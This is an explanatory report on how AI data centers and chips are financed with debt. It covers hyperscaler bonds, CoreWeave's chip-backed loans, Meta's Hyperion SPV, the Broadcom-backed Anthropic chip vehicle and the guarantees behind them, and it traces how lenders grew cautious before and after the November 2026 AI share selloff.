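# Lenders' scrutiny of AI data center and chip debt after the November 2026 selloff

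## How AI data centers and chips are paid for with borrowed money

On November 9, 2026, days after AI-related shares fell sharply, Reuters reported that banks and credit investors were examining loans and bonds for AI data centers and chips more closely, and that some were reluctant to lend more (*Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff*, 2026). A lender's risk on this debt depends mostly on whose payments it relies on and what it can seize if those payments stop.

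### Borrowers, tenants and lenders

The largest borrowers are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Through 2024 they paid for most of their capital spending with cash from their operations. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, says in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that this spending reached about $380 billion in 2025 and was heading for roughly double that in 2026, which would exceed their operating cash flow. To fill part of the gap, the five companies sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, against an average of about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024.

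Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that buy AI chips largely with borrowed money and rent out the computing power. Their finances are much weaker. CoreWeave owed $25.15 billion at the end of March 2026 and held $2.24 billion of unrestricted cash, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). Its net interest expense for the first quarter was $536 million, about a quarter of its $2.08 billion in revenue.

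Data center developers find land and power, put up the building and lease it out. Several of them, including TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, used to mine cryptocurrency and already had sites with large power connections, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026). A lender to such a company mainly considers whether the tenant can pay, because the rent repays the loan.

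Hyperscalers make the best tenants because rating agencies rate their debt investment grade (BBB- or better on the most common scale). The AI companies that create much of the demand have weaker credit. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (March 2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and in effect relied on the credit of the hyperscalers that served them. In June, KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. The rating became public only in October, as 许 reported in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, citing documents that the *Financial Times* had obtained. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November. Bond investors still expected the agencies to rate its debt below investment grade because it had committed to spend about $900.9 billion on computing through 2045, according to International Business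 Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026).

One grade matters this much because many insurers and pension funds operate under rules that keep them from holding much debt rated below investment grade (第一财经, *AI巨头，或获垃圾级评级*, 2026). These institutions are major lenders. They buy bonds directly, as bond funds do, and supply money to private credit, the investment funds and insurers that make loans outside the banks and the public bond market. Banks make their own loans and arrange loans for others.

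Hepp estimates the debt at about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of project and data center finance, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion that specialist computing companies have borrowed against chips and similar assets. He also estimates about $200 billion of private credit, but this figure is less certain than the others because nobody publishes a total.

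### What a 200-megawatt campus costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus built to train AI models costs $8.2 billion, a little over two-thirds of it for computing equipment. The campus draws about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs $2.2 billion, at $11 million per megawatt. Substations, transmission lines and the grid connection add $0.4 billion. He assumes that 70 percent of the capacity, or 140 megawatts, goes to AI training hardware at $40 million per megawatt, which adds $5.6 billion.

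That works out to $41 million per megawatt, well above the $21 million to $31 million that Cleary Gottlieb gives for a data center with its chips and servers installed. The two sources give consistent figures for the building, which Cleary Gottlieb puts at $8 million to $14 million, so the difference is in the equipment. On either estimate, chips make up a very large part of the amount to be financed, and they wear out first.

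A data center building lasts for decades, but Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of an AI chip at around seven years and notes that some people think it is closer to three. Hepp compares a loan against chips with a mortgage, because the lender can take the collateral and sell it if the borrower stops paying. But most houses hold their value, while faster chips replace the current ones every two or three years and used chips have no settled price. Van Nieuwerburgh prefers the comparison with aircraft leasing but finds that it fails for the same reasons.

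A lender can wait ten or twenty years to be repaid when a building secures the loan, but needs its money back in about five when the collateral is chips. The shorter term makes the borrower's annual payments much higher. If a company borrowed the whole $2.6 billion for building and power and repaid it evenly over twenty years, it would owe $130 million of principal a year. If it borrowed $5.6 billion for equipment and repaid it evenly over five years, it would owe $1.12 billion of principal a year.

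Lenders usually finance 70 to 80 percent of the building and power, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, which on this campus would be $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion. The owners supply the rest. Hyperscalers have tended to buy the equipment with their own money. Most neoclouds cannot, so they have to borrow against the chips.

### Four kinds of debt

When a hyperscaler issues corporate bonds, the whole company owes the debt. Investors usually have no claim on any particular data center, and they rely on the company's advertising, software and cloud revenue, as well as on AI, for repayment. Bonds are the cheapest way for a hyperscaler to borrow, but they add to the debt on its balance sheet, and some hyperscalers have paid more to keep debt off it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that financing Meta's Hyperion campus through a separate entity cost at least one percentage point a year more than Meta's own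 bonds would have.

A project loan goes to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a legal entity that owns one project and borrows against it. TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), is a fairly typical example. TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent to construct buildings with 378 megawatts of computing capacity. Fluidstack, a neocloud, leases each building for ten years once it is ready and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to step in under certain conditions if Fluidstack stops paying, an arrangement known as a backstop. Fluidstack pays no rent on a building until it is finished, so these lenders also bear the risk of delay. Cleary Gottlieb warns that a delay can give the tenant the right to end the lease, and that the backstop may then never take effect.

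Chip-backed loans use the same legal device for equipment. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion this way in March 2026, with the chips and a customer contract as collateral. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the customer was Meta and the contracts were worth at least $19 billion. Moody's rated the loan A3, a solid investment grade. The loan is non-recourse, so the lenders can pursue the SPV but, with narrow exceptions, not its parent. CoreWeave's regulatory filing, carried by FinancialReports, limits the parent's guarantee to specified "bad acts".

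A second CoreWeave loan, for $2.6 billion, closed in August and shows how much the contract matters. The loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average only three. If customers leave when those contracts end, the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding others at a similar price. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, two steps below investment grade. Its interest rate was 5.5 percentage points over the benchmark for bank loans, compared with 2.25 points for the floating-rate part of the March loan. Some of that difference may reflect a change in the market between March and August rather than the contracts.

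High-yield bonds, also called junk bonds, are rated below investment grade. The term doesn't specify what the lender can seize, so the category overlaps with the others. Cleary Gottlieb calls the secured bonds of TeraWulf, Cipher Mining and Applied Digital hybrids because they combine the legal protections of a project loan with access to high-yield buyers. Bonds trade publicly, so their prices respond immediately when investor sentiment changes. Private loans rarely trade, and their holders revalue them only occasionally, so problems can take months to show up.

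### Who gets paid first

When a project fails, its owners lose their money before any lender does. Lenders who hold senior debt are repaid first, and those who hold junior debt get what remains.

The clearest published case is a June 2026 financing of Anthropic's computing equipment. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion to a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), which buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. According to Epoch AI, the senior debt has two parts, $6 billion at one percentage point over US Treasury yields and $24 billion at 5.75 percent. The chipmaker Broadcom has promised to cover shortfalls on both, up to a reported $29 billion. Its promise does not cover the junior part, which is $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent.

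If Anthropic stopped paying with all of this debt outstanding and the racks sold for $32 billion, the senior lenders would recover their $30 billion and the junior lenders would share the remaining $2 billion, or about 44 cents on the dollar. If the racks sold for only $20 billion, Broadcom would owe the senior lenders the missing $10 billion and the junior lenders would get nothing. The real sums would be smaller, because the SPV draws the money in about 16 stages and the lease payments gradually reduce the debt. The junior lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more than the holders of the larger senior part for taking this greater risk. Epoch AI treats that gap as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth, because part of the gap compensates the junior lenders for being repaid after the senior lenders.

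Holders of a neocloud's ordinary bonds have a weak claim on its chips. A subsidiary owns the chips behind CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan, for example, and the lenders have a claim on both the subsidiary's assets and its shares. CoreWeave's other creditors can collect from those chips only after the loan is repaid.

### How lenders measure price and risk

Five terms come up constantly in reports on this market.

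| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon | The fixed interest on a bond each year, as a share of its face value | A $1,000 bond with a 6 percent coupon pays $60 a year |
| Yield | The annual return to a buyer at the current price, if all payments arrive | With ten years to run, that bond yields 6 percent at $1,000 and about 7.5 percent at $900 |
| Spread | The extra yield over a government bond of similar maturity, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) | 7.5 percent against 4.5 percent is a spread of 300 basis points |
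| Credit default swap (CDS) | A contract that insures a lender against a borrower's default | At 150 basis points, cover on $10 million of debt costs $150,000 a year |
| Debt service coverage ratio | Cash available in a period divided by the interest and principal due | $135 million of cash against $100 million due is a ratio of 1.35 |

A bond's coupon is fixed when it is issued, so later news changes only its price. When a bond trades below its face value, or "below par", buyers are demanding a higher yield than the coupon, and the company would have to pay roughly that yield on its next bond. Reuters found that Meta and SpaceX bonds were trading below par in early November. Bank of America analyst Yuri Seliger told Reuters that spreads on ten-year hyperscaler debt had widened by about 50 basis points since the start of 2026. That adds $50 million a year in interest on $10 billion of new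 bonds, a minor expense for Meta. Most loans to neoclouds have a floating rate, quoted as a margin over SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing, rather than over a government bond yield.

A CDS price also shows roughly how likely investors think a default is. If lenders expect to recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default, they stand to lose 60, so a price of 150 basis points implies about a 2.5 percent chance of default a year (1.5 divided by 0.6). The estimate is rough because banks also buy these contracts to offset loans they already hold, and heavy buying for this purpose raises the price even if the expected chance of default has not changed.

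The borrower must keep its coverage ratio at or above a minimum. CoreWeave's August loan sets that minimum at 1.35, as does its $3.1 billion loan of May 2026, according to the filing on Boardroom Alpha. At exactly 1.35, the cash available could fall by about 26 percent before it no longer covered the payments. But any drop below 1.35 is a breach, which typically lets lenders hold back cash or demand new terms while the borrower can still pay.

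### Why banks sell loans on, and why they stop

Few banks want to hold a multibillion-dollar loan alone. In a process called syndication, one or two banks, the arrangers, agree on terms with the borrower, often commit to lend the whole sum, and then sell most of the loan to other banks and investors. CoreWeave announced that MUFG and Morgan Stanley structured its $8.5 billion loan, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan helped sell it to investors, and Blackstone's credit and insurance arm anchored a group of asset managers, insurers and other institutions. The May loan was sold to a wider range of investors, who could trade it afterwards. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) calls it the first publicly syndicated loan of its type.

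An arranger bears the risk between promising a loan and selling it. For example, a bank might promise to lend $1 billion and plan to keep $200 million of the loan. If buyers will pay only 97 cents on the dollar, the other $800 million sells for $776 million. Either the borrower or the bank absorbs the $24 million loss, depending on how much freedom the contract gives the bank to change the terms. If nobody buys, the bank holds the full $1 billion, five times what it planned to keep.

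That loan also counts toward the caps banks set on lending to any one borrower or industry. A bank with a $40 billion cap and $38 billion already lent has to turn down even a sound $3 billion loan. Banks set these caps because loans that look separate can go bad together. A hyperscaler's bond, a developer's construction loan and a neocloud's chip loan have different borrowers and collateral, but all three depend on continued demand for AI computing. At JPMorgan, the property category that includes data centers had reached $29 billion by the end of September 2026, or 12 percent of the bank's commercial real estate loans, up from 8 percent three years earlier, according to Reuters. The category also covers other income-producing buildings, so the data center share is smaller.

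A bank can make room for more lending by selling loans or by buying credit default swaps (CDS). 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) describes this use of the CDS market. Neither method removes the risk from the financial system, and some of it returns to banks. Hepp finds that private credit funds and similar investors hold most of the positions that take losses first, while banks hold positions that take losses later. But banks also provide funding lines to the vehicles that finance data centers, as the Bank for International Settlements points out in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). A bank that sells a data center loan to such a vehicle and then lends to the vehicle still depends on the same tenant's rent.

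## 2025 to June 2026: easy lending and the guarantees behind it

Until the summer of 2026, companies had little trouble borrowing for AI data centers and chips. By October 2025, companies tied to AI owed $1.2 trillion and had overtaken US banks as the largest group of borrowers in the investment-grade market, according to *Data center financing* (Hughes, 2026). Hepp notes for Chicago Booth that the hyperscalers sold more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Companies with weak credit also borrowed heavily, often with a stronger company guaranteeing the debt.

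### Why lenders were eager

Private credit funds had raised large sums that they still had to lend. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that private lenders had $200 billion to $250 billion in the data center sector by March 2026. Data centers suited these funds because a single campus can absorb billions of dollars and the tenants often have high credit ratings. The funds also mind complicated contracts less than most lenders do.

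Morgan Stanley forecast in August 2025 that the hyperscalers' additional computing would cost about $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, and that they would need outside investors for a little over half of it. It expected private credit to supply about $800 billion, four times as much as corporate bonds.

Data center vacancy was also at a record low in early 2026, and rents were rising at a record rate. Developers usually signed a tenant before they built. Optimists said that if one tenant left, others would want the space and the chips. All of this was evidence of a shortage in 2026, but some of the loans run into the 2040s.

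A developer with no credit rating can sell highly rated bonds if it has the right tenant. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that the tenant's credit and the guarantee behind the rent set the highest rating the bond can get, and that careful drafting of the lease can only help the bond reach it. If a hyperscaler leases the whole campus from a fixed date and guarantees the rent or the property's value, the bond's rating is close to the hyperscaler's own. If the tenant has no rating and the hyperscaler's support is late, capped or absent, the bond is usually high-yield. Google's support at Lake Mariner starts only when each lease does, which helps explain the 7.75 percent rate on that debt.

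By 2026, investors charged little extra when a hyperscaler guaranteed the rent instead of leasing the data center itself. One developer sold bonds for two new campuses about six weeks apart. A hyperscaler leased the space directly at Beacon Point in Texas, while at River Bend in Louisiana a hyperscaler guaranteed the rent of an unrated tenant. Clifford Chance reports that the Beacon Point bonds paid only about 20 basis points less, or $2 million a year on each $1 billion. Some of that gap may reflect differences in timing and in protections against construction risk.

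Some borrowers asked for much more than a building would cost. Bloomberg's *AI Data Center Boom Sparks Fears of Glut Amid Lending Frenzy* (2025) describes one that sought a loan for 150 percent of a data center's construction cost. The owner would then have none of its own money in the building, and the lender would rely entirely on future rent.

Still, lenders were less optimistic than shareholders. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a January bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, said share prices had run far ahead of pricing in debt markets. It called the risks to financial stability moderate, provided AI companies met the high earnings investors expected.

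### How Meta financed Hyperion

Hyperion is a campus of about 2 gigawatts in Richland Parish, Louisiana, that Meta began building in December 2024. In October 2025, Meta moved the project into a joint venture, keeping 20 percent and selling the other 80 percent to funds run by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm.

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the price at about $2.5 billion, but Meta (2025) announced that the Blue Owl funds had put about $7 billion of cash into the venture and that the venture had paid Meta about $3 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure matches 80 percent of the roughly $3.1 billion left after subtracting the project's debt from its value. The $7 billion may include borrowed money, since Meta said debt would supply part of Blue Owl's capital.

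Beignet Investor, an SPV set up for the project, raised $27.3 billion on October 16, 2025, in what was then the largest investment-grade corporate bond sale in US history. Pimco, the bond manager, bought nearly $18 billion of the bonds and cut its holding by about half within a year. The bonds yield 6.58 percent and mature in 2049, and Beignet repays the principal gradually. S&P rated them A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

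The debt equals about 90 percent of the project's $30.4 billion value, well above the usual 70 to 80 percent. By a similar measure, Meta's own debt was about 25 percent at the end of 2025. The project's cost covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips.

Meta is the only tenant. It will start paying rent when the campus opens, which Van Nieuwerburgh expects in 2029, under a series of four-year leases that can run until the bonds mature. At each renewal, Meta can give up all or part of the campus. Four-year terms suit Meta because it expects to use a generation of chips for about that long. But the bonds run for 24 years, and on the leases alone, bondholders could count on only four years of rent. Rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that a tenant is free to refuse, as Clifford Chance points out.

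A residual value guarantee protects the bondholders if Meta leaves. The venture puts the property up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if it sells for less than an agreed minimum. Suppose Meta left in 2037, when the minimum was $18 billion, and the campus sold for $11 billion (both figures are invented). Meta would owe $7 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the actual minimums are high enough to repay the bonds.

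Meta's payment under the guarantee has a cap. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, which include all four lease renewal dates, after years 4, 8, 12 and 16. If Meta renews at the last date, it pays rent until the bonds mature.

Meta also bears the cost of construction delays and overruns, so the bondholders face very little risk as long as Meta keeps its promises. Advait Arun, who studies infrastructure finance at the Center for Public Enterprise, told Hughes that investors treated the bond as if it gave them direct exposure to Meta's balance sheet, although legally it doesn't.

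The project has little cash to spare. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) cites an estimate from the Brookings version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper that the project has $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments. If the cash fell by more than about 11 percent, it would no longer cover the payments. CoreWeave's May and August loans require at least $1.35 for every $1.

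Schmedders considers this margin far too thin, but the ratio matters less at Hyperion than it would at a neocloud because the money comes from one tenant's rent, which doesn't depend on how much the chips are used. The $1.12 is enough as long as Meta rents the whole campus and pays on time, and even $1.35 wouldn't have been enough if Meta stopped paying. The thin margin would matter most if Meta gave up part of the campus, because the remaining rent might not cover the debt and the bondholders would need the guarantee.

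### What Meta gained and what it paid

Meta pays for this arrangement through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the bonds cost 1.2 percentage points more than Meta's ordinary debt would have. That is about $330 million a year on the full $27.3 billion, and he puts the total at $5.7 billion over the life of the bonds.

The bonds' price soon rose from 100 to 110, which lowered the yield to 5.68 percent, and Pimco made about $2 billion. If the yield on Meta's own debt hadn't changed, three-quarters of the original premium would have disappeared. Meta's rent still had to cover interest at 6.58 percent. Part of the premium probably existed because fewer investors could buy the bonds or had reason to, not because of default risk. Beignet sold them to a limited group of institutions, and Bloomberg's main bond indexes don't include them.

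In return, Meta kept the debt off its balance sheet and retained the option to leave. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the effect on its share price was worth far more than the extra interest. Investors value Meta as a fast-growing software company, and heavy debt tied to buildings would make it look more like a utility or a landlord. His argument assumes that shareholders pay attention to reported debt and overlook obligations described elsewhere in the accounts. By early 2026 that assumption was doubtful for Hyperion. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) points out that a deal meant to be invisible had attracted everyone's attention.

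A US company has to record the rent for a future renewal only when it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Van Nieuwerburgh takes to mean a likelihood of about 70 percent. It has to record a residual value guarantee only when a payment is probable. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta has a 60 percent chance of renewing in 2033. It would not have to record the rent, because 60 percent is below the threshold. It would not have to record the guarantee either, because the chance of a payment is at most 40 percent.

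Van Nieuwerburgh objects that one of these two liabilities is certain to arise. This is slightly overstated, because Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed minimum. S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above that minimum. But Meta is most likely to leave when it needs less computing than it planned. Other companies might need less then too, and the campus could sell for much less than its appraised value.

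Moody's took a stricter view in February 2026. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) quotes Moody's analyst David Gonzales as saying that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Moody's warned that it might add such obligations to a company's debt when it set ratings. EY, Meta's auditor, approved the accounting but flagged it in its report as an especially difficult judgment. Beignet had hired S&P to assess the financing. S&P's rating may have been right, but the bonds had no other rating for investors to compare it with.

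Hyperion is a small part of the hyperscalers' lease commitments. The five companies doubled these commitments in 2025 to $969 billion, according to Moody's, and more than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets. S&P similarly counts about $675 billion in leases that the companies had signed but that had not yet begun. Either figure is larger than the $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds that Hepp identifies. Rent falls due over many years, so these commitments are less pressing than the same amount of debt due soon, but the companies have to pay both from the same cash.

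Initial data center leases used to last 10 to 15 years. Some now last only four, partly because tenants worry that their chips will become obsolete and don't know how profitable AI will be. IFR saw little immediate danger to the ratings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. Oracle had much less room for a downgrade, since its rating was only two steps above junk. If Moody's view made off-balance-sheet deals less attractive, the hyperscalers would have to sell more bonds in their own names.

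### Loans against chips

Lenders have much less experience with chips than with buildings, but they quickly became comfortable lending against chips. In 2024, CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion from a group that included Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and CDPQ, a Canadian pension manager. Hughes reports that CoreWeave had taken out more than $12 billion in loans by late 2025, mostly at 10 to 14 percent, with one portion at 17 percent. In March 2026, the fixed-rate part of its $8.5 billion loan had an interest rate of only about 5.9 percent, according to Converge Digest. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the loan, called it the first investment-grade financing secured by AI chips.

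CoreWeave was still a risky borrower, losing $740 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Energy Mag. Its March loan was cheap mainly because of Meta's contract, which lasts as long as the debt. Lenders were also willing to accept more risk for more interest. CoreWeave (2026) announced that investors had offered much more than the $3.1 billion it borrowed in May, although Moody's and Fitch both rated that loan below investment grade.

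How much a lender will advance depends on the customer. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes an earlier loan in which the lenders advanced 90 percent against one class of contract and 75 percent against another. Press reports link these classes to Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave's contracts are generally take-or-pay, so the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the computers, but only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity. A lender that relies on Meta's credit therefore also relies on CoreWeave to get the machines running on time.

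The length of the contract also matters. Suppose a neocloud buys chips for 100 and borrows 80 to do so. It repays the loan at 16 a year for five years, but its only customer has signed for three. When the contract ends, the neocloud has repaid 48 and still owes 32. If it can't find another customer and the chips sell for 25, the lender is short by 7.

The table repeats this invented example with other loan sizes and resale prices.

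| Loan against chips costing 100 | Owed after three years | Lender's loss if chips sell for 40 | Loss if they sell for 25 | Loss if they sell for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 80 | 32 | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| 90 | 36 | 0 | 11 | 21 |

With a five-year contract, the customer's payments could repay the whole loan, so the resale price wouldn't matter. The lender could also avoid a loss on the three-year contract if the neocloud found a new customer for the last two years and that customer paid enough to cover running costs, interest and 16 a year of principal.

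CoreWeave's August 2026 loan has the same two-year gap. It allows CoreWeave to renew the contracts or rent the capacity to someone else. CoreWeave (2026) presented the loan as a sign that lenders were confident in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. The lenders accepted the risk but charged a high rate for it. CoreWeave also argued that shorter contracts often command higher prices. Higher prices help the lenders only if the extra money goes toward repaying the loan sooner or stays in reserve for them.

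Nobody has good evidence on whether 40, 25 or 15 is the most realistic resale price. Hyperscalers depreciate their chips over five or six years, but that schedule is based on an assumed useful life, not on a price anyone has offered. Much also depends on who else is selling. One neocloud could probably find buyers for its chips in a strong market. Hepp warns that if several large AI companies stopped paying at once, their chips would reach the market together and sell for less.

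### Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity

In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to cover part of CoreWeave's risk of losing customers. The agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, requires Nvidia to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others and runs until April 13, 2032, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave, Nvidia sign $6.3 billion order for cloud computing capacity* (2025).

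Hepp sees this as a chipmaker guaranteeing the value of its own hardware so that lenders will accept it as collateral. But Nvidia has promised to pay for computing capacity rather than to buy back chips. In the invented example, Nvidia would take over as the customer in the fourth year, and its payments would help repay the remaining 32. The chips might still sell for only 25, but nobody would need to sell them. The promise also lasts slightly longer than CoreWeave's March loan (due March 2032) and its August loan (due September 2031).

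The $6.3 billion, however, is only about a quarter of what CoreWeave owed at the end of March 2026. If Nvidia paid it evenly until April 2032, CoreWeave would receive just under $1 billion a year, or about 11 percent of its revenue at the rate of early 2026. That might replace a medium-sized customer, but not Microsoft, which according to Schmedders supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

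### The vehicle that buys Anthropic's chips

Broadcom made a much larger promise in June 2026, when it set up the AI XPV Platform with Apollo and Blackstone. This SPV buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Apollo (2026) announced $35 billion in financing. Epoch AI puts the debt at $34.5 billion, split into the senior and junior parts described earlier.

Anthropic had a short financial record for a borrower of this size. When it announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By May 2026 the rate had passed $47 billion, but lenders had seen only a few months of revenue near that level. Anthropic's payments over the five-year lease are supposed to repay the debt, so the lenders don't have CoreWeave's problem of contracts that end before the debt is repaid. Their main risk is that Anthropic stops paying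 before the lease ends.

In that case, Broadcom can either take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy the racks and then cover any shortfall to the senior lenders. Its promise is reportedly capped at $1 billion less than the total senior debt, so even with all of that debt outstanding, the senior lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom couldn't pay. Hepp concludes that the senior lenders' claim is on Broadcom's promise and the junior lenders' is on the chips.

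Broadcom gets a large sale in exchange for its guarantee. As the racks arrive, the SPV pays for them with the lenders' money, and Broadcom takes the risk that Anthropic won't pay for them later. The companies' joint announcement didn't mention the guarantee. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Broadcom was backing both senior parts of the debt.

Google plays a similar role for the buildings. Lake Mariner is one of five projects for Anthropic's computers that have raised about $15.2 billion of debt with Google's conditional support. In return for its support at Lake Mariner, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf. Arun told Hughes that this kind of support between suppliers and customers was a warning sign but "not a red one yet", since suppliers in many industries help their customers pay. He was more concerned about how much construction depended on promises the AI companies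 didn't have the cash to keep.

### When the guarantees would come due

Each of these promises moves risk to a company with better credit, so lenders charged less. The senior lenders to Anthropic's SPV accepted rates close to what Broadcom pays on its own debt, according to Chicago Booth's Hepp. He thinks they may be relying on Broadcom too much, because its guarantee is weakest when they would need it. He compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that guaranteed complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis and then faced claims on much of it at the same time.

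The risk to Broadcom depends on why Anthropic stops paying. If Anthropic lost its customers to a competitor, the competitor would need more computing, so the racks would keep much of their value and Broadcom could probably find another tenant or buyer. Broadcom would owe little, and its own business would be healthy. If demand for AI computing fell everywhere, Anthropic's competitors would have spare chips, the racks would sell for very little, and Broadcom would owe many billions of dollars just as its customers were cutting their orders.

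Nvidia has the same problem with CoreWeave. It could easily afford to pay for CoreWeave's unsold capacity if the cause were CoreWeave's own poor service or high prices. But if neoclouds in general couldn't rent out the Nvidia chips they already had, they wouldn't buy many new ones, and Nvidia would have to pay for unused capacity while its own sales were falling.

According to Epoch AI, the main reason for confidence in these guarantees is that Broadcom and Google have operated for much longer than Anthropic and have more varied sources of cash. Broadcom sells infrastructure software as well as chips, so a fall in AI spending would reduce its income without eliminating it. Broadcom could also take over Anthropic's lease and pay over several years instead of selling the racks when prices are low. The amount it might owe shrinks with every payment Anthropic makes. The bond insurers were in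 a weaker position because guarantees were their main business.

This answer is good for one $35 billion financing but less convincing for the whole program, which Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone intend to extend to more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. The first deal has $30 billion of Broadcom-backed debt for slightly more than one gigawatt. At the same ratio, 20 gigawatts would involve nearly $600 billion. Broadcom hasn't committed to anything like that, and some of the early debt would be repaid before the last racks arrived. But Broadcom may not be able to afford twenty such guarantees, even if it can easily afford one, especially if they all come due in the same slump.

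Borrowing could also become harder without any default. Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, describes a loop in which long-term contracts raise the value of AI companies, which lets them borrow more to pay for more infrastructure. If investors come to doubt that customers will honor or renew their contracts, the companies' value falls and they can borrow less. They then buy fewer chips, which reduces the income of the suppliers that gave the guarantees.

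Meta's guarantee is less exposed to this loop because Meta earns most of its money from advertising. It could leave Hyperion during an AI slump and still have the cash to pay what it owed. But Meta also provides this kind of support to a second SPV, Sopaipilla, which raised about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock funds own 80 percent of the campus. When S&P later changed its outlook on Meta to negative, a warning that it might lower the rating, it did the same for both SPVs, Schmedders reports. Investors who had bought both sets of bonds to spread their risk were relying on Meta's guarantees for both.

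## July to October 2026: lenders become cautious before the selloff

Lenders to AI data centers began asking for better terms, mostly higher yields and stronger contracts, in August 2026, more than two months before AI-related shares fell on November 5. By late October some banks and insurers had nearly reached their limits on lending to the industry, and bond investors thought CoreWeave might well default.

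### Higher Treasury yields and more competition for buyers

Lenders base the interest rates they charge companies on government bond yields, which had risen. Patterson and Mallaby noted in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, that the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds had reached 5.31 percent, the highest since 2007.

Higher yields on safe bonds made risky data center bonds harder to sell. Some investors had accepted long construction periods and inexperienced developers for the extra yield. 华尔街见闻's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026) cites a banker who told The Information that these investors could now earn nearly as much on something safer.

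The hyperscalers were selling bonds to many of the same investors. By about the end of September, they had issued nearly $160 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026. Over the same months, the spread on their debt rose by about 25 basis points, compared with 4 for investment-grade companies in general. Investors demanded the highest spreads on long-term debt. Patterson and Mallaby give the example of Meta, whose four-year debt yielded 41 basis points more than Treasury bonds, while its bond due in 2066 yielded more than 7 percent, or 140 to 180 basis points more than the 30-year Treasury.

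Officials partly blamed the technology companies for the rise in Treasury yields. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies sell medium-term bonds instead of long-term ones. Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh said in September that their borrowing was crowding out other issuers. Patterson and Mallaby accept that the borrowing had some effect but mainly blame inflation, policy uncertainty and a federal deficit of almost $2 trillion a year. The relative sizes support their view, since $160 billion is about half a percent of the $32 trillion Treasury market. If they are right, developers could not expect Treasury yields to fall much even if the hyperscalers borrowed less.

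Borrowing costs also rose for owners of finished data centers. Many of them sell asset-backed securities, which are bonds to be repaid from rent. Carolyn Campbell, a Morgan Stanley strategist quoted by 金融界, said in October that yields on the highest-rated data center bonds had risen from less than 5 percent at the start of the year to nearly 7 percent. An extra two percentage points on $1 billion of debt costs $20 million a year, and an owner with a long lease usually can't raise the rent to cover it. Campbell thought such bonds would become much harder to issue at around 8 percent. Sales of data center asset-backed securities and commercial mortgage bonds came to about $22 billion for the year so far, barely level with 2025.

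Global AI debt issuance of all kinds fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). June may have been unusually high because Apollo and its partners committed $34.5 billion that month to buy chips for Anthropic. If the June figure includes that whole deal, September issuance was still 71 percent below the remaining $78.5 billion.

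Issuance can fall because companies want to borrow less or because lenders offer less. The higher spreads suggest it fell mainly because lenders offered less, since a drop in companies' demand for debt should not have raised their borrowing costs. But monthly totals are erratic. In the last week of October, the big technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars, which may have matched the total for all of September.

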